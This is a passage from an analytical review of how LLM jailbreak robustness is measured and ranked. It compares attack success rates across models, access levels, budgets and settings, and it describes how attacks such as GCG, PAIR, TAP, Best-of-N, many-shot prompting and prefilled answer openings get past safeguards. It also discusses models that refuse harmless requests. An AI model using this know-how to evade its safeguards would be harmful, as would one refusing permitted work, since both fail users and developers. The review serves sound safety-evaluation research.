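So Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under TAP comes almost entirely from replying less often. Under PAP, which uses persuasion, Fable 5 also resists better when it does reply. Its tendency to reply less often is about equally strong under both attacks, as one would expect of a general trait.

Franco concludes that the difference under TAP largely reflects refusal rates rather than robustness. That fairly describes the figures, but an attack that gets no reply has still failed, so Fable 5 did produce fewer harmful answers. A model that returns nothing to half of all adversarial prompts may also fail to answer harmless requests, but the study included none to check this. An empty reply could also come from a filter or a technical fault.

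The percentages of harmful replies are also hard to compare because the models replied to different prompts. If Fable 5 did not reply to the most obvious attacks, it replied mainly to better disguised ones, and its 9.7% could be a better result than Opus 4.8's 10.1% on an easier mix. If it instead did not reply to the attacks most likely to work, the comparison would make it look more robust than it is.

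Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker model, but Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker and a different model guiding TAP's search. A stronger attacker can raise ASR, so Fable 5.1 may look weaker than it is. Franco argues that the new attacker can't explain the whole difference, because a better attacker should help PAP and TAP about equally and should not make a target safer. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, ASR rose about 18-fold under PAP but less than doubled under TAP, and TAP's ASR on child-safety requests fell. A real change in the model is therefore likely, but nobody has rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

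Coverage was uneven too. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were also tested against PAIR and a set of static disguises, but Fable 5.1 was tested against neither. Fable 5 again had lower rates than Opus 4.8, at 4.7% against 7.7% under PAIR and 0.04% against 0.17% under the disguises, but the PAIR tests covered only 27 of the 55 types of harm for Fable 5 and 38 for Opus 4.8. The study's tables are a better guide than its text, because they contradict the text's claims that PAP is the most effective attack on Fable 5.1 and that the two Fable models don't differ under TAP once empty replies are left out.

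All three models come from Anthropic, which has since released newer ones. The study therefore shows that one model can be more robust than closely related models against several attacks, but not that it is the most robust model overall.

### A model of general and attack-specific robustness

One equation can describe both a lead that holds against every attack and an order that changes. Let p be the probability that attack a succeeds against model m. Then

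log(p / (1 − p)) = sₐ − rₘ + uₘₐ

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50% and negative when p is lower. The strength of the attack is sₐ, and the general robustness of the model is rₘ. The term uₘₐ is specific to each pair of model and attack, and is positive if the attack works better on that model than sₐ and rₘ predict. The u terms average zero for each model and for each attack, since otherwise part of a model's general robustness could be counted as u.

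If every u is zero, the model with the highest r leads against every attack. A stronger attack raises everyone's ASR but can't change the order. With the u terms included, model A is more robust than model B against attack a when

r_A − r_B > u_Aa − u_Ba

The order therefore reverses only when the pair-specific terms favor B by more than A's general lead.

Suppose a suffix attack has strength 0 and a multi-turn conversation has strength 1. Model A has general robustness 2 and model B has 1. A is also unusually good against suffixes, and B against conversations. This lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by c for the attack that each model handles well and raises them by c for the other.

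| c | Model A: suffix / conversation | Model B: suffix / conversation | More robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% / 27% | 27% / 50% | A against both |
| 0.3 | 9% / 33% | 33% / 43% | A against both |
| 0.8 | 6% / 45% | 45% / 31% | A against the suffix, B against the conversation |

*ASR in an invented example. The order reverses once c is above 0.5.*

In the middle row, A is stronger against every attack even though both models have attack-specific strengths. Robustness can therefore be partly attack-specific even when one model dominates. It can also be partly general when the ranking reverses from one attack to another.

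The same calculation applies to Franco's results, where Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 in log-odds by 0.57 under TAP and by 1.99 under PAP. Its general lead is the average, 1.28, which the pair-specific terms lower by 0.71 under TAP and raise by 0.71 under PAP. Because that shift is smaller than the general lead, Fable 5 stays ahead under both attacks.

Fable 5 dominates Fable 5.1 on the overall figures, but on child-safety requests their order depends on the attack. TAP succeeded on 10.2% of these requests against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, while PAP succeeded on 0.1% and 4.6%, respectively. The pair-specific terms outweigh Fable 5's general lead here, although its PAP figure rests on a single success.

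Like any average over attacks, r depends on the mix, so "general" can only mean general across the attacks that someone has tried.

When one model is much more robust than another in general, the pair-specific terms rarely change which of them better resists a given attack. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, even Mousetrap, the most effective attack on GPT-OSS-120B, was more successful against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it succeeded 100% of the time. FAR.AI's cost estimates also suggest a large general difference, since two of four leading models were much more expensive to break than the others. Reversals are most likely among models with similar general robustness, which are often the ones a buyer has to choose between.

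### Estimates of a common factor

Researchers have begun to estimate how much of a model's safety a single number can capture. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. For each benchmark, they fitted

P(safe response) = σ(a(θ − b))

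Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, the log-odds of an unsafe response are b − θ, which is the earlier equation without its pair-specific term. A larger a widens the gaps between models, but their order is the same for any positive a. Explaining a reversal that isn't due to chance therefore requires more than one ability per model.

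The researchers estimated θ separately for eight safety benchmarks and then looked for common factors in the scores of 134 models. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. The first, which they called refusal strictness, covers three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Scores on those two correlate at 0.89, so models that refuse one set of harmful requests tend to refuse the other.

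The same strict models refused more harmless requests. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Much of what looks like general robustness may therefore be a general reluctance to answer, which could also explain Fable 5's lead under TAP.

The 47% is not an estimate of how much of jailbreak resistance is general. The eight benchmarks measure different behaviors, and one tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Separating r from u would require running a series of attack methods on the same requests, which none of the benchmarks does.

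Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied jailbreaks more directly in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent 2,622 prompts, most of them adversarial, to 79 models. They converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then placed models with similar replies close together on a map, the "behavioral geometry" of the title. They predicted a new model's ASR from its nearest neighbors on the map.

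Replies to harmless prompts predicted attack success rate (ASR) about as well as replies to a typical category of harmful ones. The researchers suggest the map captures a model's general behavior rather than its weakness on particular topics. The map may predict ASR partly because models from the same developer write alike and share safety training. But for most categories, it predicted a model's ASR better than the average ASR of the developer's other models did.

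Helm and colleagues also tried a Rasch model, which gives each AI model a single ability and each prompt a single difficulty, with no pair-specific term. It predicted a model's overall ASR from replies to only five prompts, with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding the map reduced the error to 10.8 points. This is good evidence that models differ in overall susceptibility and that a short test can detect the difference. It is only weak evidence about rank reversals, because the Rasch model predicted an average. The prompts also varied by type of harm rather than by attack method, and each was the last message of a multi-turn attack, sent without the earlier conversation.

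General robustness can also change without retraining. Helm and colleagues tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), and its ASR ranged from 22% to 80%. In another experiment, they defended models by adding an example of a refused attack to each prompt, which mostly made the models refuse more of everything. The share of harmless requests that the models answered, as scored by a search for refusal phrases, fell from 73% to 41%, roughly matching the reduction in ASR.

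The pair-specific term is easiest to see in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), in which Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 small models. The models came from 75 separate runs of pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, with three runs on each of 25 datasets. Each run produced two models that differed only in the order of the examples in their later training.

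For each model, the researchers measured how often it failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for two models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Most of the pattern of failures is therefore common to all the models, because some prompts are stronger than others. The rest depends much more on the individual run than on the data.

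Some of the prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates, which let the researchers estimate the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request for every model. They subtracted both estimates to isolate the effects of particular combinations of template and request. These effects were more strongly correlated between models from the same pretraining run than between models that shared only their data, and the difference in correlation grew from 0.210 before the subtraction to 0.525 after it.

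The dataset accounted for about 49% of the variance between models in how often they failed overall, the individual run for 32%, and the order of the later training examples for 19%, though these estimates are rough. So a model's overall susceptibility and its pattern of weaknesses can have partly different causes, which fits the split between r and u.

The differences were large enough to change which attack worked best. The most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs with the same data. This change in the ranking of attacks shows that some effects are specific to a particular combination of model and attack. Whether those effects also change the ranking of two models depends on how far apart the models are in general robustness.

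Chang and colleagues tested only static prompts and models with up to a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. Their automated judge also missed so many refusals that it put the average failure rate at 53%, which a check against human labels lowered to 28%. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses by hand, models from the same run still had more similar results than models from different runs. Since every model had the same safety training, some attack-specific robustness may come from chance events in pretraining.

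## Comparisons in which attackers had unequal access

A model can also look robust because nobody could run the strongest attacks on it. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama 2 and use its gradients to search for jailbreaks. The developers of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude keep the weights private, so outside researchers can only send prompts, including ones they built on another model, and read the replies. If a table ranks both kinds of model together, a closed model may rank higher partly because attackers had less access to it.

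To decide whether two scores are comparable, Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and the conditions the attacker works under, including information and resources. One such condition is whether the attacker builds prompts on the target itself (a direct attack) or on another model (a transfer attack). A direct score for one model and a transfer score for another estimate different probabilities, so testing more requests doesn't make them comparable. The researchers liken such mismatches to a medical study that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

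### Direct and transferred suffixes in HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues ran three versions of GCG. Two attack the target model directly. The original finds a separate suffix for each request, and the other looks for one suffix that works on many requests. The third, the transferred version, looks for a shared suffix that works on four open models at once, and the researchers then tried that suffix on every model.

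| Model | Direct, separate suffixes | Direct, shared suffix | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36.0% | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 83.5% | 75.5% | 46.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 56.0% | 46.3% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | not run | not run | 14.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not run | not run | 21.0% |
| Claude 2 | not run | not run | 1.2% |

*ASR on the 200 standard behaviors, from Mazeika and colleagues.*

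Under the transferred GCG suffixes, which both models faced, Llama 2 7B is slightly more robust than GPT-4 Turbo, but the gap is small enough to be chance. Comparing each model's highest GCG figure instead makes GPT-4 Turbo look clearly more robust, at 21.0% against 34.5% for Llama 2 7B. Claude 2 is the most robust in both comparisons. The closed models' cells for direct search are blank, so the table doesn't show how any of them would have done against it.

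Even the 16.8% for Llama 2 7B is not a true transfer score, because the researchers built the suffixes on that model, along with Llama 2 13B and two sizes of Vicuna. Llama 2 70B was not one of these four models, so its score is a better measure of transfer, although it is closely related to two of them.

Only part of the drop from 34.5% to 16.8% comes from the change in access. Sharing one suffix between requests lowers the rate to 20.0% even when the attacker still has the target's gradients. Spreading the search over four models accounts for the last 3.2 points. On Llama 2 70B, the transferred suffixes did better than the shared suffix optimized directly on that model.

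No simple correction turns a transferred score into a direct one. HarmBench reports both scores for 15 models besides the four used to build the suffixes. The direct score is about 10 points higher on average, but the difference ranges from 37.5 points higher on Qwen 14B to 26.4 points lower on Orca 2 7B. Orca 2 7B is much more robust than Qwen 14B against direct GCG but much less robust against transferred GCG. The transferred suffixes did better only on the two Orca 2 models. This may be because those models descend from Llama 2, as the four source models do, but Llama 2 70B shows no such effect.

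Across all 19 models with both scores, the rank correlation between direct and transferred GCG is 0.66, compared with 0.89 between the two direct versions. Running the search on other models therefore changed the ranking considerably more than sharing a suffix did.

Orca 2 7B also shows that a direct score is not a ceiling. An attacker who has the weights can still use every attack that works without them. If B is the set of black-box and transfer attacks and W the larger set available with the weights, then

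max ASR over W ≥ max ASR over B

An attacker with Orca's weights could thus succeed at least 82.4% of the time, although direct GCG reached only 56.0%.

Blank cells can distort averages in either direction. Here they make a closed model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, look less robust than R2D2. On the eight tests run on both models, GPT-4 has an average ASR of 24.9% and R2D2 has 28.7%. R2D2's average drops to 18.0% when the eight tests that were not run on GPT-4 are included. Six of those were token searches, which R2D2's training had prepared it for.

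### The LLM-Adaptive results in Security Cube

Unequal access could also explain the most uneven row in Security Cube. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) introduced LLM-Adaptive, which puts the request into a template and makes random changes to a suffix, keeping those that make an agreeing reply more probable. The attack needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. Xu and colleagues describe it in one place as a black-box attack that uses a substitute model, and in another as a gradient-based, white-box attack.

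| Model | Weights | Token probabilities available | ASR, HarmBench requests | ASR, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | All | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | All | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | All | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | All | 95% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | All | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | Not reported | 95% | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | None on Claude models in 2024 | 5% | 8% |
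| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | Not reported | 0% | not run |
| o1-mini | Closed | Not reported | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Closed | Not reported | 0% | 74% |

*Success rates from Xu and colleagues; the entry on Claude's token probabilities is from Andriushchenko and colleagues. Anyone who runs an open model can compute all its token probabilities.*

On the HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against six models and at most 5% of the time against four. All four are closed, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is also closed, and the attack succeeded against it 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates to recent advances in safety training. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which are about as recent but almost always failed to resist the attack. A natural next step would be to check which closed models' interfaces reported token probabilities,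 but the study doesn't include this information. It lists only whether a model is open and whether users can download it or must go through an interface.

Missing token probabilities are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they can't account for Qwen2.5-Max's jump from 0% to 74% on the new requests. If the probabilities were unavailable in one run, they were presumably unavailable in the other too.

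Attacks can also succeed without the target's token probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke every Claude model of the time with a 100% success rate, either by transferring prompts or by supplying the opening of the answer. Xu and colleagues ruled out supplied openings but tested transfer. LLM-Adaptive prompts that they built on one model and sent to three other open models worked 43% of the time, on average 0.46 times their success rate on the source model. If losing the target's probabilities only halved the success rate, the attack would work about 45% of the time on the closed models, rather than the 0% to 5% observed. This comparison is rough because the three open models were probably easier targets. The low rates could reflect real robustness in o1-mini and Claude, but they could also come from filters or a version of the attack that didn't run properly.

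This one row affects the middle of the ranking. Removing it changes Qwen2.5-Max's average ASR from 35.1% to 38.0% and Llama 3 8B's from 41.6% to 37.0%, which leaves them practically tied. o1-mini still has the lowest average, and its two large losses to Gemini are unaffected because both attacks need only text and both models are closed. HarmBench's reversals between open models also came from comparisons with equal access. So unequal access can create or hide a rank reversal, but it doesn't explain the clearest ones.

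### System prompts and supplied openings

Someone who runs an open model can rewrite or delete its system prompt, while a chatbot user gets the one the developer chose. Chouldechova and colleagues count changes to the system prompt and sampling settings as possible parts of an attack. Helm and colleagues found with Gemma 3 4B that the system prompt alone can matter a great deal. A test that runs an open model without a system prompt and a closed one with hidden safety instructions therefore measures the effect of those instructions as well as differences between the models.

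Some interfaces also let the user write the opening of the model's answer, which the model then continues. This can be a powerful attack because models tend to refuse in their first few words. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer.

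The developer of a closed model can switch this option off, but anyone who runs a model's weights always has it. Interfaces can't always be ranked by how much access they give, however. In 2024, Claude's interface hid token probabilities but let users write the opening of the model's reply, which Andriushchenko and colleagues describe as a weakness specific to that interface. Two models can therefore both be called "black-box" even if attackers could do different things to each.

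### Ways to equalize access

The simplest way to equalize access is to let every attacker see only the text a model returns. Franco sent prompts to all three Claude models through the same interface and used only their text responses, because an outside attacker would have nothing else. FAR.AI likewise tested four models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Limiting comparisons to text-only attacks discards some of the best evidence about open models. In HarmBench, no attack that used an attacker model to write prompts succeeded more than 15% of the time against any of the three Llama 2 models, while direct GCG succeeded 28% to 36% of the time. A text-only test would have made these models look considerably stronger.

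Even when attackers have equal access, results can differ for reasons other than safety. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with matched requests and settings. Attacks that transform or split up the request were less successful against the models with public weights than against the others. But the researchers warn that a low attack success rate can mean that a model failed to carry out the transformed request, not that it was safer.

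Another remedy is to build the prompts on one source model and send the same prompts to every target. The attack then can't adapt to any target, and the results depend on how closely each one resembles the source. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) illustrates this with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly changing a picture. Changes built on a separately trained substitute worked less well than changes built on an exact copy of the target. The researchers then reconstructed approximate copies from measurements of the target's power use. With enough measurements, attacks built on these copies worked as well as attacks built on the exact one. A transfer test can therefore make a language model look less robust because it is related to the source.

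The effect of transfer also depends on the attack. In the test by Xu and colleagues, GPTFuzzer's prompts averaged 0.31 times their source-model success rate on the target models, while PAIR's averaged 1.34 times. The researchers suggest that a ratio above 1 arises when the source model has stronger safeguards than the target. Using several unrelated source models would make the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but testers would still have to choose which to include.

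Researchers can also publish a separate ranking for each level of access. Hong and colleagues place gray-box attackers, who get limited signals such as token probabilities, between black-box and white-box attackers. Separate rankings keep the white-box results without mixing them with weaker tests, but they give no overall order. Someone choosing between an open and a closed model can use only the black-box ranking. Separate rankings are still probably the least misleading choice, because they leave the gaps in the evidence visible.

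### Realistic access and full access

Franco's method reflects the view that testers should have the same access as real attackers. Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder, so a ranking of how easily people can misuse each model should take that secrecy into account.

Applied consistently, this view counts heavily against open models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that bad actors have both stronger closed models with safeguards and weaker open models without them, because modest fine-tuning can remove an open model's safety training. Someone who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak prompt, so a low ASR under PAIR or GCG offers little protection. Developers also can't repair copies already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that a jailbreak that works on such a model can circulate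 and keep working indefinitely.

The argument for white-box testing is that it can reveal weaknesses before attackers find an easier way to exploit them. For example, the suffixes that Zou and colleagues found using open models' gradients also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This supports the argument only partly, because they ran the white-box search on the open models, not on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

White-box tests can also miss weaknesses that simpler attacks find. R2D2 withstood direct GCG, but TAP usually broke it with only text access. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that R2D2 was also very sensitive to prompts containing examples for it to imitate. So testers with full access still need to run black-box attacks.

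Whether testers should use realistic or equal access depends on the purpose of the ranking. To find out which model is easier to misuse today, they should use realistic access, including fine-tuning for open models. To find out which model's safety training generalizes better, they need equal access to every model, preferably including the weights. Only the developer of a closed model can run a test that uses its weights or let someone else run one.

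## Experiments that vary the attacker's budget, helper model and settings

Even with equal access, two research groups can run very different versions of the same attack. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Best-of-N attack, which makes random changes such as shuffling and capitalizing letters. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the researchers put the attack's success rate on o1-mini at 69.2% after 3,000 samples, but in Security Cube it succeeded against the same model only 3.5% of the time.

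The number of tries probably explains most of this gap. Xu and colleagues report that Best-of-N used about 29,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded only 11% of the time, so most runs must have reached their limit. If that limit had been the 10,000 tries that Hughes and colleagues allowed, each try would have used only about three tokens, so the version in Security Cube must have stopped far earlier.

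### Repeated tries can reverse a ranking

If each independent try succeeds with probability p, N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, so the ASR for a set of K requests is an average:

ASR@N = 1 − (1/K) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)^N

Here pᵢ is the chance that a single try works on request i, and ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of N tries works.

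Suppose 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed against model A, whatever the request. Against model B, half of the attempts succeed on a tenth of the requests, and none succeed on the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |

*ASR@N in an invented example.*

On a single try, B fails five times as often as A. From the eleventh try on, B is the more robust model, because the attacker has already succeeded on the few requests where B is weak and will never succeed on the others. The ASR for one try depends on the average of the pᵢ, but the ASR for many tries depends on how many requests have a pᵢ at or near zero.

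Real models also differ in how much the difficulty of requests varies. *Escaping Alignment* measured this variation for five small open models by adding random noise to harmful requests. Its fitted values imply that on Llama 3.1 8B, one try succeeds about 20% of the time and 100 tries succeed on about 85% of requests. On Gemma 2 9B, the implied figures are about 6% and 96%. Difficulty varies more on Llama, so it has both more easy requests and more very hard ones. These figures don't show which model is safer, because the study chose a different noise level for each model. Its main judge was also lenient. In a check on another model, people considered only 14% of the flagged answers harmful.

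The judge's errors also build up over many tries, because each extra answer gives it another chance to mistake a failed attack for a success, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly robust model will show a 63% attack success rate after 100 tries, the same as model A. A judge accurate enough for a single answer may therefore be useless for a long attack. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason.

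### Growth with more samples and more examples

Hughes and colleagues tested Best-of-N on 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. With 100 altered versions of each request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. The final rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For most models, the curve roughly followed

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

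where a sets the height of the curve and b how quickly success grows. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 samples predicted the ASR at 10,000 text samples with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The models differed widely in a, but many had similar values of b. Two models with the same b keep the same order however many samples the attacker takes, so this experiment gives less reason to expect reversals than the invented example does. The size of the gap between two models still depends on when the test stops. For the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the eventual jailbreaks came within the first 100 samples, compared with 22% to 30% for the Gemini models. Stopping at 100 samples would therefore have made the Gemini models look three to five times as robust as they did at 10,000.

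Many-shot prompts show a similar pattern, with the number of examples in place of the number of samples. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to hundreds of examples. As examples were added, the harmful answer became more likely along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Ordinary safety fine-tuning changed the height of the line but barely changed its slope, so an attacker needs more examples, but a long enough prompt still works. If fine-tuning doubles the height of a line with an exponent of 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many examples to get back to the same point.

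Attackers can also combine the two kinds of budget, and the result can't always be predicted from either attack's score. A prompt with 100 examples succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 6.3% of the time on its own. When Hughes and colleagues added it to Best-of-N, the number of samples needed for a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Later work has mostly tried to predict large attacks from small ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, this gives

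ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is smaller when more requests have a pᵢ close to zero. If α is 0.5, the attacker must make four times as many tries to halve the share of unbroken requests. If α is 0.25, halving it takes sixteen times as many.

Using 100 tries per request, the formula predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 points. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its pᵢ, had an average error of 12.0 points. The simpler method fails on hard requests because it treats a request with no observed successes as unbreakable. A request that succeeds on average once in 500 tries has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100.

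Researchers disagree about what happens at still larger budgets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that an adversarial string in the prompt can change slow, polynomial growth in success into exponential growth. *Escaping Alignment* finds no fixed power law in its data and attributes the late exponential growth to the small number of requests. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve reflects only that request, and the chance of failing on any single request always shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. A benchmark with a few hundred requests is therefore too small to resolve the disagreement, and predictions far beyond the number of tries measured depend on which formula is right.

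At large budgets, success rates barely separate models because most models fail on nearly everything. Feng and colleagues found success rates of at least 88% after 1,000 tries for every combination of attack, model and judge except one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), an attack with ten tries broke all 50 requests on Qwen3 8B and 48 of the 50 on Llama 3.1 70B. The number of tries needed to reach a fixed success rate then separates models better. Feng and colleagues needed 484 random text changes per request but only 320 prompts from a trained attacker model to break 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B.

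Getting a jailbreak to work every time is harder than getting it to work once. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful Best-of-N prompts again, they worked only about 30% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore adds a stricter score, which counts a request as broken only if all k tries succeed and so falls as k rises. This score suits an attacker who wants a prompt to share or sell, while the usual score, which requires only one success, is enough for someone who wants one set of instructions.

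### The attacker model and the depth of the search

PAIR and TAP also depend on the model that writes the attack prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The ASR followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the difference between the two models' scores on a general knowledge test.

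This can distort a ranking even when every target faces the same attacker. Suppose one target is slightly less capable than the attacker and another is far more capable. The second may do well only because the attacker is too weak to test it, and a better attacker could remove its lead. A result from an old attacker model is therefore weak evidence of how a new target would do against a current attacker. Changing the attacker between targets is worse, which is why the Fable 5.1 results in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* are hard to compare with those for the other two models.

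A longer search may add less than the design of these attacks suggests. *LIAR* (2024) reexamined PAIR with GPT-3.5 as the target and attributed most of PAIR's success to the first prompts it sampled, before any revision. On that evidence, PAIR works largely as a Best-of-N attack whose samples are well-written prompts. The result also fits Mehrotra and colleagues' finding that TAP succeeds much less often without branching, which supplies more prompts at each step. Both tests used older OpenAI models as targets, so feedback may matter more against models that a first prompt rarely jailbreaks.

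Comparisons that run GCG for its default number of steps can also be misleading. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG reaches a substantial success rate with far fewer steps and uses compute more efficiently that way. In a paper that compares a new attack with GCG at the default setting, GCG will appear to need a lot of compute, partly because of when the researchers chose to stop it.

The stopping rule matters as well as the number of steps. Some attacks optimize a prompt and then test only the final version, while others judge every answer along the way and stop at the first success. Beyer and colleagues call these single-trial and many-trial attacks and argue that researchers should report them separately. Judging every step of GCG turns it from a single-trial attack into a many-trial one without changing the search.

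### Output length and other settings

The limit on answer length can change an ASR even if the attacker does nothing differently. Mazeika and colleagues found an effect of up to 30% with judges that search for set phrases. HarmBench's own judge depends less on length. A short limit may cut off an answer before it becomes harmful, or before the model changes course and refuses. Models that reach the harmful content at different speeds could therefore change rank when the limit changes, although the experiment didn't test this.

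A fixed token limit may be unfair to reasoning models, which write many tokens before they answer. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed ordinary models 1,024 tokens and reasoning models 3,072, but gave the judge at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible answer. Beyer and colleagues prefer to judge the full answer, as a real user would see it.

Small technical choices can also change an attack's measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several settings that a competent researcher might choose. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on how they formatted the conversation, which tokens they let the search use and how precisely they stored the model's weights. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single whitespace token lowered the success rate by 28%. Errors like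 this make a model look safer than it is, and they are easy to miss because the whitespace is invisible in the finished text.

Randomness in the target's answers helps Best-of-N more against some models than others. When Hughes and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0 instead of 1, the attack's success rate fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, more than half of Gemini's original 50%. Many benchmarks use temperature 0 because it makes results easier to repeat, but most chatbots use a higher one.

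An ordinary system prompt can have an even larger effect, and the effect depends on the attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then tried the same jailbreaks again after giving each model a personality. On Llama 2 7B, instructions to be conscientious raised the success rate of LLM-Adaptive from 2% to 58%. The same instructions raised PAIR's success rate by 4 percentage points and did not change that of AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreaks by recombining prompts.

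In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. Some personalities made attacks less successful, and AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. The reductions are weaker evidence than the increases, which came without any new search, because the attacker had fitted the prompts to the default state and could have searched again. None of the personalities made a model comply with a plain harmful request, so testing without jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

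### Unequal costs in one table

In Security Cube, Xu and colleagues measured the tokens and time that each attack used per request on Llama 3 8B, counting both the target and any helper models. Token use and time varied between attacks.

| Attack | Tokens | Seconds | ASR on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttacker | 889 | 15 | 57.5% |
| Multijail | 1,827 | 106 | 47.0% |
| Flip | 2,406 | 10 | 19.5% |
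| CipherChat | 3,890 | 30 | 20.5% |
| ReNeLLM | 5,682 | 48 | 66.0% |
| DrAttack | 13,734 | 283 | 15.5% |
| PAP | 13,790 | 48 | 39.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 15,959 | 121 | 23.0% |
| Best-of-N | 28,781 | 127 | 11.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 57,205 | 428 | 40.0% |
| PAIR | 74,162 | 112 | 37.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 81,789 | 336 | 68.0% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 444,005 | 668 | 97.0% |

*Cost per request and ASR, from Xu and colleagues.*

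Using more tokens doesn't reliably make an attack more successful. ReNeLLM succeeds nearly as often as ActorBreaker with about a fourteenth of the tokens, and CodeAttacker succeeds more often than nine attacks that use more tokens. Based on average token use, an attacker limited to 10,000 tokens per request could run only the first five attacks, and Llama's worst result would be 66.0% instead of 97.0%.

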